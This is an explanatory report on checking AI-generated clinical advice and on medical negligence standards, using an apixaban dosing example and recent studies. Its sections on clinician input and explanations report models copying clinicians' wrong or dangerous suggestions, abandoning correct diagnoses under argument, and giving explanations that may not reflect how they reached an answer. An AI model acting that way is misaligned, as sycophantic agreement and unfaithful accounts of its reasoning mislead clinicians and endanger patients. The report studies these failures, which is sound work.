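# Checking AI-Generated Clinical Recommendations and the Standard of Care

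## How clinical language models give advice, and what negligence law asks of clinicians

A clinical language model is a large language model, a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to generate text, that gives clinicians advice about diagnosis or treatment. Some are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and others are products for medical use only. Their recommendations about what to diagnose, order, prescribe or do for a particular patient are often good and sometimes wrong. Under professional guidance, clinicians should verify a recommendation, meaning check that particular output, before acting on it. When a clinician acts on a wrong recommendation and a patient is harmed as a result, the clinician's conduct is judged in negligence law against the standard of care, which is the level of care expected of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.

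The largest study of how clinicians use AI, published in JAMA in October 2026, covers OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. The study did not grade the answers, and three of its authors come from the company, as Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers AI use more broadly and found that 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. About 39% used AI to summarise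 research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

### From question to recommendation

Take a clinician who asks how much apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The software first joins everything the model will work from into one long piece of text: standing instructions from the vendor, the question, and whatever part of the patient's record the clinician has pasted in or the hospital's system has supplied. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the sequence, and the calculation runs again. For an input x, the probability of a whole answer y with the tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yn is the product

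P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

No term in that product stands for whether the answer is true, or right for this woman.

The probabilities come from training. The developer first adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the text of books, articles and web pages well, then, in later stages, adjusts them again to favour answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Both kinds of training favour truth indirectly, since correct statements about common drugs recur throughout the medical literature and graders mark down errors. The most likely continuation is therefore very often correct. Many current models also generate lengthy reasoning before they answer, which helps on hard problems. But where a detail is rare, or the literature is sparse or contradictory, a wrong number may be about as probable as the right one, and the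 sentence containing it will read just as fluently.

Many medical products add retrieval to a language model. Before the model generates an answer, a search program finds the passages that best match the question in a collection of documents, such as journal articles and guidelines, and adds them to the input so that the model can base its answer on them. OpenEvidence works this way, with curated sources and explicit citations, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, with case details if needed, and gets a written answer with references. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, report that the company's chief executive prefers to describe the product as a search engine and not an "answer engine". That description is a little generous, because a search engine returns documents, whereas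 OpenEvidence returns new text that a model has generated from documents and that can differ from what they say.

Errors can enter at any of these points. The usual dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day, but US labelling halves it for patients who meet two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. Suppose the woman weighs 58 kg. She should get 2.5 mg twice a day. If her weight is recorded only in a nursing note that the model was not given, the answer may well be 5 mg, fluently written and with a genuine reference to a large trial. The model may also have her weight but leave out the exception. That is an omission, meaning that the answer lacks a relevant fact or option. Or it may give the exception with a cut-off of 50 kg. That is a hallucination, a statement that is fabricated or not supported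 by the source or record it should rest on. Retrieval makes the wrong cut-off less likely but does not rule it out, and it does not supply the missing weight.

Evidence on how often this happens in ordinary practice is still limited. In *Promise or Precaution*, an exploratory study of OpenEvidence, eleven clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions, and about 88% of the results were rated completely or almost entirely accurate. However, the study included only 80 evaluations, and the researchers did the rating themselves. Developers and researchers have mostly tested these tools on hypothetical or exam-style questions, so Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Clinicians regularly use both general and specialised models, but Spichak,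 in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, finds a lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether either kind improves patient outcomes.

### The four elements of negligence

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to prove four things: that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that the clinician's conduct breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

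A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when a clinician has consulted a model about a patient already under treatment. Hall argues in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that professional responsibility starts when a provider begins to undertake a patient's care, and American courts have tended to place that moment early, sometimes as soon as the patient made an appointment.

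Causation is harder to prove, and many claims fail on it. The claimant must prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. Some patients bleed even on the correct dose of apixaban, so if the woman in the example had a haemorrhage on 5 mg, she would need to show that 2.5 mg would probably have prevented it. If she complains that the clinician failed to check the model's answer, she would also need to show that a proper check would probably have exposed the mistake.

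Most of the argument about AI advice concerns breach, which depends on how the clinician decided. A bad result alone does not prove it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains that under English law, liability follows from failing to make a reasonable choice, not from making the wrong one. A clinician can therefore follow a wrong recommendation without being negligent. Reckless reliance on a model can also continue for years without a claim if no patient is harmed.

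### How courts fix the standard of care

English courts compare the defendant with an ordinary skilled doctor in the same field. The standard is objective, so they do not lower it for inexperience, but they do expect a doctor with special knowledge to use it. Berz writes about diagnostic systems that find patterns in data, not generative models, but the tests in the English cases apply to clinical decisions of any kind.

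The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs and without holding him down, and he was severely injured. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* rule, a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed the rule in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, holding that a judge may not find negligence simply by preferring one respectable school of medical thought to another.

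On its own, *Bolam* nearly lets the profession decide its own cases. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) set a limit. Experts disagreed about whether it was defensible not to intubate a child who later died. The House of Lords held that professional opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical and defensible basis and the experts weighed the relative risks and benefits in forming it. The family still lost, because the judgment against intubation met that test. But courts have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic technology when a small chance of serious harm made that decision illogical. Courts consider how likely and how grave the harm was, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and how useful the defendant's activity is. Each of these factors matters for checking AI advice, because a check is a precaution that takes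 time.

American law traditionally left even more to the profession. In ordinary negligence cases, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question, because a whole industry can lag behind. Textbooks described an exception for doctors, whose legal standard was the customary practice of their profession. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, identifies two reasons for the exception: lay jurors should not be able to condemn what most doctors do, and courts could trust doctors to put patients before profit. The exception could produce odd results. In a 2017 Wisconsin case, the reasoning was that because custom sets the standard, the customary treatment "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

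Many states had already abandoned this position. By Peters's count, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more had endorsed the standard of a reasonable physician, together about 40% of the states. Peters, who advised the drafters of the new rule and favours it, admits that confusing case law makes an exact count virtually impossible. Even where custom was officially the standard, trial judges often let experts testify about what was acceptable, partly because nobody knew what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did.

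The new rule comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers. Its restatements set out the common law on a subject, with some changes the institute thinks would improve it. Courts often consult them but do not have to follow them. In 2024 the institute's members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) quotes Section 5 of the approved draft, which defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the state of medical knowledge and the resources at the provider's location. Custom still counts as evidence, but a jury may find that the usual practice falls short of what doctors themselves regard as competent.

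The drafters did not mean to let juries devise their own standards of medical care. Their commentary treats *Helling v. Carey* as an anomaly. In that 1974 case, Washington's highest court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely screen people under 40 and the risk at her age was one in 25,000. Under section 6, a patient normally needs a qualified expert to establish breach. Clinicians may cite compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of proper care, but a patient may not use a departure from one to establish breach. English courts, by contrast, may infer negligence when a clinician departs from established protocols without explanation.

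Adoption will be gradual. Many American courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now, according to the JAMA abstract reprinted in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). The choice of rule could matter a good deal for AI advice. If most hospital doctors came to act on a model's answer after a glance, a strict custom rule would make that glance the standard of care. Under section 5, an expert could testify that competent doctors do not regard a glance as enough, whatever most of them do, and under *Bolitho* a judge could ask whether the practice has a logical basis. How courts would decide is a matter of inference. An executive of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company said in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) that, as of October 2025, there was no documented US malpractice case with AI at the centre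 of the claim.

### The argument for a duty to check

In the absence of cases, the advice to clinicians is fairly uniform. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI*, a paper on using AI in evidence-based practice, recommends that physicians confirm a model's references or suggested practices with other resources, and makes them responsible for vetting the sources. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is "as a confirmatory tool". Behind such advice lies an argument that runs roughly like this:

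1. A reasonably competent clinician relies on advice only with good grounds for trusting it.
2. For AI advice, those grounds come from checking it.
3. So a clinician who acts on unchecked AI advice falls below the standard of care.

The first premise is consistent with *Bolitho*, since acting on advice for no good reason is hard to defend as logical. The second is appealing because language models differ from human colleagues. A cardiologist who gives an opinion on the apixaban dose has a licence, years of training and a reputation in the hospital, and will have to answer for that opinion. A language model has none of these, and its fluency is no substitute, so the clinician's only grounds for relying on its answer seem to be the content of the answer. Whether evidence about the system as a whole could provide grounds instead is open to dispute, as is the step from good grounds to the legal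 standard.

The argument also assumes that an ordinary clinician with ordinary time will usually notice when a recommendation is wrong. Figures on use give some reason to doubt this. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions in the OpenEvidence study fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Bihorac observes that a consultation helps most with these questions, but clinicians are also least able to recognise wrong answers to them. References help only partly. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that accompanied the JAMA study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the model has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

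In the apixaban case, too, a clinician who knows the rule about age and weight will see at once that 5 mg is wrong for a woman of 82 who weighs 58 kg, but had little need to ask the model. One who does not know the rule has to find it elsewhere, and the answer may not indicate that a rule exists. If most clinicians who do not know the rule would miss the error even after an honest attempt to check, a patient could prove that her doctor skipped the check and still lose on causation, so a duty to check would do little to protect her.

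## What it means to check a recommendation, and why it is hard

To verify a recommendation, a clinician has to establish four things:

1. The cited source exists.
2. The source contains what the answer attributes to it.
3. The answer interprets the source correctly, including its exceptions, the patients it covers and the strength of its evidence.
4. The advice follows from the evidence as a whole and suits this patient.

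*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the work in much the same way and finds that each step is harder than the last. A doctor can follow a link and find the relevant passage quickly. Judging whether an answer has overstated a finding or applied it to the wrong population takes much longer, because the doctor has to understand the underlying research. Ashoo, a physician, asks "who has the time" to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits the patient.

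An answer can look good without having passed any of these checks. It may resemble what a competent doctor would write, include an explanation or a list of references, or sound completely confident. A clinician can observe all of this from the text alone. Verification means comparing the text with something outside it, such as the cited document or the patient's current weight. Verification does not guarantee that an answer is right, since the guideline behind it may be out of date, and an answer may be right without it. But it gives a clinician a reason to rely on an answer that does not depend on how well the answer reads.

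### Checking the apixaban dose

For the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation described earlier, a model advises apixaban 5 mg twice a day and cites the US drug label. The clinician's question included her age and a normal creatinine result. Her weight, 58 kg, appears only in an old nursing note, and the answer does not account for it.

The answer cites a real source, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban. The link opens a version from April 2025, and section 2.1 gives the recommended dose for most patients as 5 mg twice daily, as the answer says. A clinician who finds this number in the reference and stops there will have confirmed a wrong dose.

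The sentence after the cited one makes an exception for patients who meet two of the three criteria on age, weight and creatinine. The answer has therefore applied a dose for most patients to this one. The woman meets the age criterion but not the creatinine one, so her dose depends on her weight, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. The clinician has to search her notes to find that she weighs 58 kg. She meets two criteria and should get 2.5 mg, which means the advice is wrong even though its citation passes a check.

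The note is old, so someone should weigh her. If she now weighs 61 kg, just over the limit, 5 mg is right after all. *Current Real‐World Status of Off‐Label Under‐ and Over‐Dose of Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of prescribing after a procedure for atrial fibrillation, reports that low body weight was a criterion doctors commonly overlooked when they gave too much apixaban. It also warns that age, weight and kidney function change over time. Someone should check her other medicines too, because certain drugs, such as ketoconazole or ritonavir, raise apixaban levels. The FDA label halves a 5 mg dose for patients taking these drugs and advises against the combination for patients already on 2.5 mg, so neither dose is right if she takes one of them and her weight is still within the limit.

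Too little apixaban leaves a patient exposed to strokes, so choosing the lower dose whenever there is doubt is not a safe default. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* cites retrospective research that links unjustified reductions to as much as five times the risk of stroke, although some of that difference may arise because doctors reduce the dose in frailer patients. Doctors also make this mistake without AI. According to *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome*, 229 patients in the AUGUSTUS trial received the reduced dose, and 139 of them did not qualify for it, including 99 who met none of the criteria. Of the 98 patients who did qualify, 8 received the full dose. A fair assessment of a model would compare its errors with doctors' errors.

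### What the answer leaves out

Every sentence in the apixaban answer could be true. The usual dose is 5 mg, the label recommends that dose for most patients, and the drug prevents strokes. A clinician who checks the answer line by line will find no false statement, because the error is an omission. To notice it, the clinician needs some independent idea of what a complete answer would contain, whether from memory, a checklist or the label.

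Omissions are also common, at least in tools for the general public. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A language model then graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points that the overviews lost for accuracy, and false statements for 11%. The overviews earned 21.6% of the available points for completeness. Google keeps these summaries short, and the physicians had longer answers in mind when they wrote the criteria, so a clinical product might well do better.

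A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and it helps only if the right condition is on it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. The models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. A clinician could investigate every condition on such a list and never learn about the one that was missing. Newer models may do better.

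A clinician also cannot rule out an omission by checking whether the model can state the rule. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on conversations built around 32,155 recommendations from clinical guidelines. GPT-5, the best of them overall, identified the relevant recommendation in 79% of the conversations but followed it in only 63% when it had to give the advice itself. It named the right guideline in 30%, so a clinician who asked it where to look would often have gone to the wrong document.

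### How often sources support the answers

Unsupported statements are easier to count than omissions. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early study in which researchers put 1,200 medical questions to five models, split the answers into statements and used GPT-4 to compare each statement with the cited sources. Four of the models often gave web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with retrieval did not have that problem, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In one answer, it recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which current flows one way. The source it cited was real and discussed defibrillators, but covered only biphasic machines, which use less energy.

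Those models are long out of date, and recent ones are much better at quoting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models under favourable conditions. They generated 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, gave every model the same relevant sections, and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. Eleven of the models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of theirs.

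The gaps were mostly small details that the claim added. One claim recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose. More worryingly, some claims made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the guideline, or extended it from one group, such as patients with diabetes, to everyone. Quotations almost never contradicted the claim. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing support, the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The lower figure therefore measures how often a clinician would have to look beyond the quotation, and is weak evidence of how often the advice was wrong.

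Figures for other tools are lower than the best of these. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations in Google's overviews, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. A fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

Another figure in circulation, 60% to 65%, comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026). The paper had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials, meaning the risk that flaws in a trial's design or reporting had distorted its results. GPT-5 then compared each assessment, and the explanation for it, with passages from the trial report, and found support for 60% to 65% of them. Yet the assessments mostly agreed with those of human reviewers, with agreement on a simplified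 scale ranging from 78% to 98% depending on the type of bias. The models were therefore often right even when GPT-5 found no support for their assessments. Some of the missing support may have been elsewhere in the reports, since GPT-5 saw only five short passages at a time and found less support when it saw fewer. Ashoo quotes the figure under a heading about answers in which every citation is correct. This stretches the finding, because the paper tested neither citations nor treatment advice, but a reader has to open the paper to learn that.

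Human authors also often cite sources that do not fully support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) presents a small language model that checks citations. The model rated 24.4% of the citations in clinical guidelines as strongly supporting the statement and another 29.8% as partially supporting it. These ratings may be wrong, and a statement with a poor citation may still be true.

All such rates depend on how strict the judge is. Suppose a source advises against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and a model concludes that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The source does not quite establish this, because it leaves open whether some patients above 30 need a lower dose. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses this example and reports that two physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The physicians may have supplied the missing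 information from their own knowledge, which would be harder for a clinician working outside their field.

The evidence conflicts on whether answers with sound references are more likely to be right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly, and the researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. They found fabricated or misrepresented references in half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Scaled up to all 203 questions, those figures imply that about 47% of answers with bad references would be wrong, compared with about 14% of answers with sound references and 22% of answers overall. Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate it was. Overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest.

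### Why an explanation is weak evidence

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that result may occur because Google's system generates an answer first and then finds sources to match, though they could not confirm this. If it does, a clinician who reads the sources can learn about the topic but not where the advice came from.

A model's written explanation may also fail to show how it reached its recommendation. If a clinician asks why it recommended 5 mg, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the dose, one likely token after another. The answer might be that the patient's age, weight and kidney function were all considered and that she meets only one criterion for a lower dose. Because a careful doctor would write something like that, the model is likely to generate it whether or not her weight was in the input. A physician reviewing such text may be looking at what Ashoo calls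 "a plausible explanation rather than an auditable account" of the model's reasoning.

The reasoning that many models generate before an answer can somewhat more reasonably be treated as a record of how they reached it, because they calculate the answer partly from that text. The record may still be incomplete, because something in the input can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

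Explanations are still useful because they give the clinician a list of things to look up. Anyone with the label and her weight can show that the statement that she meets only one criterion is false. But an explanation is poor evidence that the things it lists played any part in producing the answer.

### When the answer repeats the clinician's own idea

Clinicians who want a second opinion often mention what they already suspect when they question the model. If the model agrees, that looks like confirmation. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such agreement is.

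The researchers took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026 and cut each one down to the patient's presentation, removing the doctors' discussion and the diagnosis. They gave the models three versions of each case. The first contained the case alone. The second added an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, drawn from the published discussion. The third added a misleading list, which omitted the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. In the second and third versions, the researchers told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran every version of every case 20 times.

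The instruction did not prevent copying. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% when the models worked alone to 93.5% when they had the list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis also appeared more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but it was on the expert's list, so Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the models had analyzed the cases better or copied the answer.

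With the misleading list, the correct diagnosis appeared less often, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost nothing. Clinicians had also rated the misleading next steps for potential harm. On average, a model configuration repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of the 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Running the same question several times and discarding the rarer suggestions would therefore remove most of the potentially fatal ones.

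Clinicians can usually recognise flattery, but they find it much harder to notice their own suggestion repeated in an AI analysis that looks independent. Agreement between the clinician and the AI is stronger evidence than either opinion alone only if they reached their opinions independently.

Arguing with the model does not reveal much either. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong one, and it abandoned a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, so a change of answer carried almost no information about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its answer too rarely. It gave up correct diagnoses only about 6% or 7% of the time, but wrong ones only about 27% of the time.

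Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the model's list before revealing their own, at least with models that conform easily. They also tried telling three models that the clinician was not confident. This recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

False facts in a question can carry over into the answer, just as false suspicions can. *New model old risks* reports that when researchers inserted one fabricated medical detail into otherwise standard cases, GPT-5 repeated or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. One extra instruction cut this to under 8%. A clinician who types 68 kg instead of 58 kg cannot count on the answer to reveal the error. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the wide differences between them suggest that later models could be more resistant.

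### When AI wrote the record

A clinician checks whether a recommendation suits a patient by comparing it with the patient's record. That comparison is informative as long as the record does not also come from a language model. Some records do, because hospitals now widely use AI to draft notes and summaries.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied what happens when one model puts an unsupported diagnosis into a record and another model summarises that record. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI documentation. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis that was absent from the record and had a model reword a passage in one of the notes, adding the diagnosis as an unresolved possibility. The control used the same reworded passage without the diagnosis, so any difference in whether the two summaries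 mentioned it could be attributed to the planted text.

The main summarising model included the planted diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that included the diagnosis nearly always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference.

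A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses had no support in the record. Seven of those had reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are small, and they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in hospitals because Liu and colleagues planted the errors themselves. The team also did not test the most capable commercial models.

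Verification can be circular. The woman's record might include an AI-drafted clinic letter stating that she does not meet the criteria for a reduced dose. A clinician who checks the 5 mg recommendation against that letter will find that they agree, but her weight may be missing from both. Only a source independent of both, such as the nursing note or a set of scales, can expose the error, and the clinician may have no way of knowing that a model drafted the letter.

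### Whether checking saves time

All this checking takes time, and saving time is a large part of the reason for asking a model in the first place. Say that a clinician would need a time T to answer a question unaided, A to put it to the model and read the answer, and C to check the answer. If the check fails, the clinician has to do the original work after all. Where that happens in a share q of cases, using the model saves time on average only if

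A + C + qT < T

which means that C must be less than (1 − q)T − A. For a question that would take ten minutes unaided, with one minute to ask and one answer in ten rejected, the check has to take less than eight minutes. For a question that would take two minutes, it has to take less than 48 seconds, which is barely enough to open the drug label and find the right section.

A full check can easily take as long as doing the work without AI. If a physician has to read the studies, interpret them and form a conclusion to know whether the model's conclusion is right, Ashoo asks, "Why use an AI at all?" A busy clinician can always save time by checking less, and clinicians often miss errors even when they do check.

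One answer to Ashoo is that a model can be useful even if it lengthens the consultation, because it may suggest a diagnosis the clinician would never have considered.

Another is that judging an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A rare disease may take years to suspect, yet one genetic test may confirm it. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in a guideline, and software can do some of this work. When one of the quotations that Zhang and colleagues studied fully supports a claim, the clinician can check the claim against the guideline's own words without opening another document. A clinician can also check the apixaban dose in a minute or so with the label open and the woman's current weight, creatinine and medicines at hand.

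In each of these cases, a single finding or a short list of facts decides the question. An answer is harder to check when it amounts to a claim that nothing is missing, for example that no more serious condition could explain a headache. To confirm that, a clinician has to consider the other conditions, and there is no agreed list of them. A choice between treatments based on several conflicting studies is also hard to check quickly. The model may have described every study accurately and still weighed them badly, and the clinician can find that out only by weighing them again. Clinicians tend to want help most with these kinds of questions.

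These checks are quick only if the clinician knows which facts would settle the question. For a clinician who has never heard of the weight criterion, C also includes the time it takes to find out what to check.

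## How well clinicians catch the errors

Checking protects a patient only if it exposes the error. Researchers measure how often it does by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they act on the wrong advice. Clinicians often do better on average with the advice than without it, but they also miss many of the errors. Some of the same habits lead to both the better average and the missed errors.

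### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, links it particularly to time pressure and heavy workloads. Hospitals often introduce AI tools to relieve busy clinicians, but busy clinicians may review the output less carefully.

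A clinician can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers often measure it with two rates that come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the advice and then answers again. The adoption rate covers cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right:

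adoption rate = cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong and the advice was right

The resistance rate covers cases in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong:

resistance rate = cases in which the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right and the advice was wrong

The adoption rate is technically called relative AI reliance, and the resistance rate is called relative self-reliance. A clinician who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has an adoption rate of 0% and a resistance rate of 100%. A perfect checker would score 100% on both.

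The two rates exclude cases in which the clinician and the advice were both wrong, although these can also harm patients. They also apply only to clinicians who form an opinion before looking at the advice, and many people ask a model because they have no opinion yet. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

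### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then a year old.

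Half of the physicians got the recommendations as the model generated them. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. Ashoo cites these diagnosis figures, rather than the average scores, as the trial's accuracy result.

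Reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than 14 points. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes physicians who may never have seen a planted error. Three of the six cases in the affected group also had sound recommendations. If the scores average all six cases and the whole gap came from the other three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those.

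The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction in AI, including instruction on evaluating output critically, did not prevent the loss. Ashoo also concludes that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show this because every participant was trained. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that a trial without an untrained group cannot measure the effect of training. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

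### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A physician may also be misled by a colleague's confident but mistaken note, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is fair as a criticism of the design, because Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice. That comparison tests whether the content of the advice matters, but not whether its source does.

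A comparison group of physicians who read the same wrong recommendations, but believed they came from a human consultant, would show whether the effect is specific to AI. If their performance fell as much as that of the physicians who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the trial would have measured a general tendency to follow bad advice. A smaller drop would mean that part of the effect came from believing the advice was from AI.

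The 14-point gap combines any harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of any help from right ones. Measuring the harm separately would require a comparison group of clinicians who received no advice.

An older experiment included a group who were told that the advice came from a human. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

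The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both groups, regardless of the labeled source. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. Clinicians' stated trust in AI may therefore not reliably predict how they use it.

That result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though not conclusively. The participants read images several years before most doctors had used a chatbot, and the advice lacked the long, fluent explanations that language models produce. A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave participants only correct advice. In that experiment the label did matter, and physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI.

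Both of Gaube's groups received advice, so some participants might have missed the same diagnoses without it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and compared those who read AI explanations with those who read none. Misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate than those who read none, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

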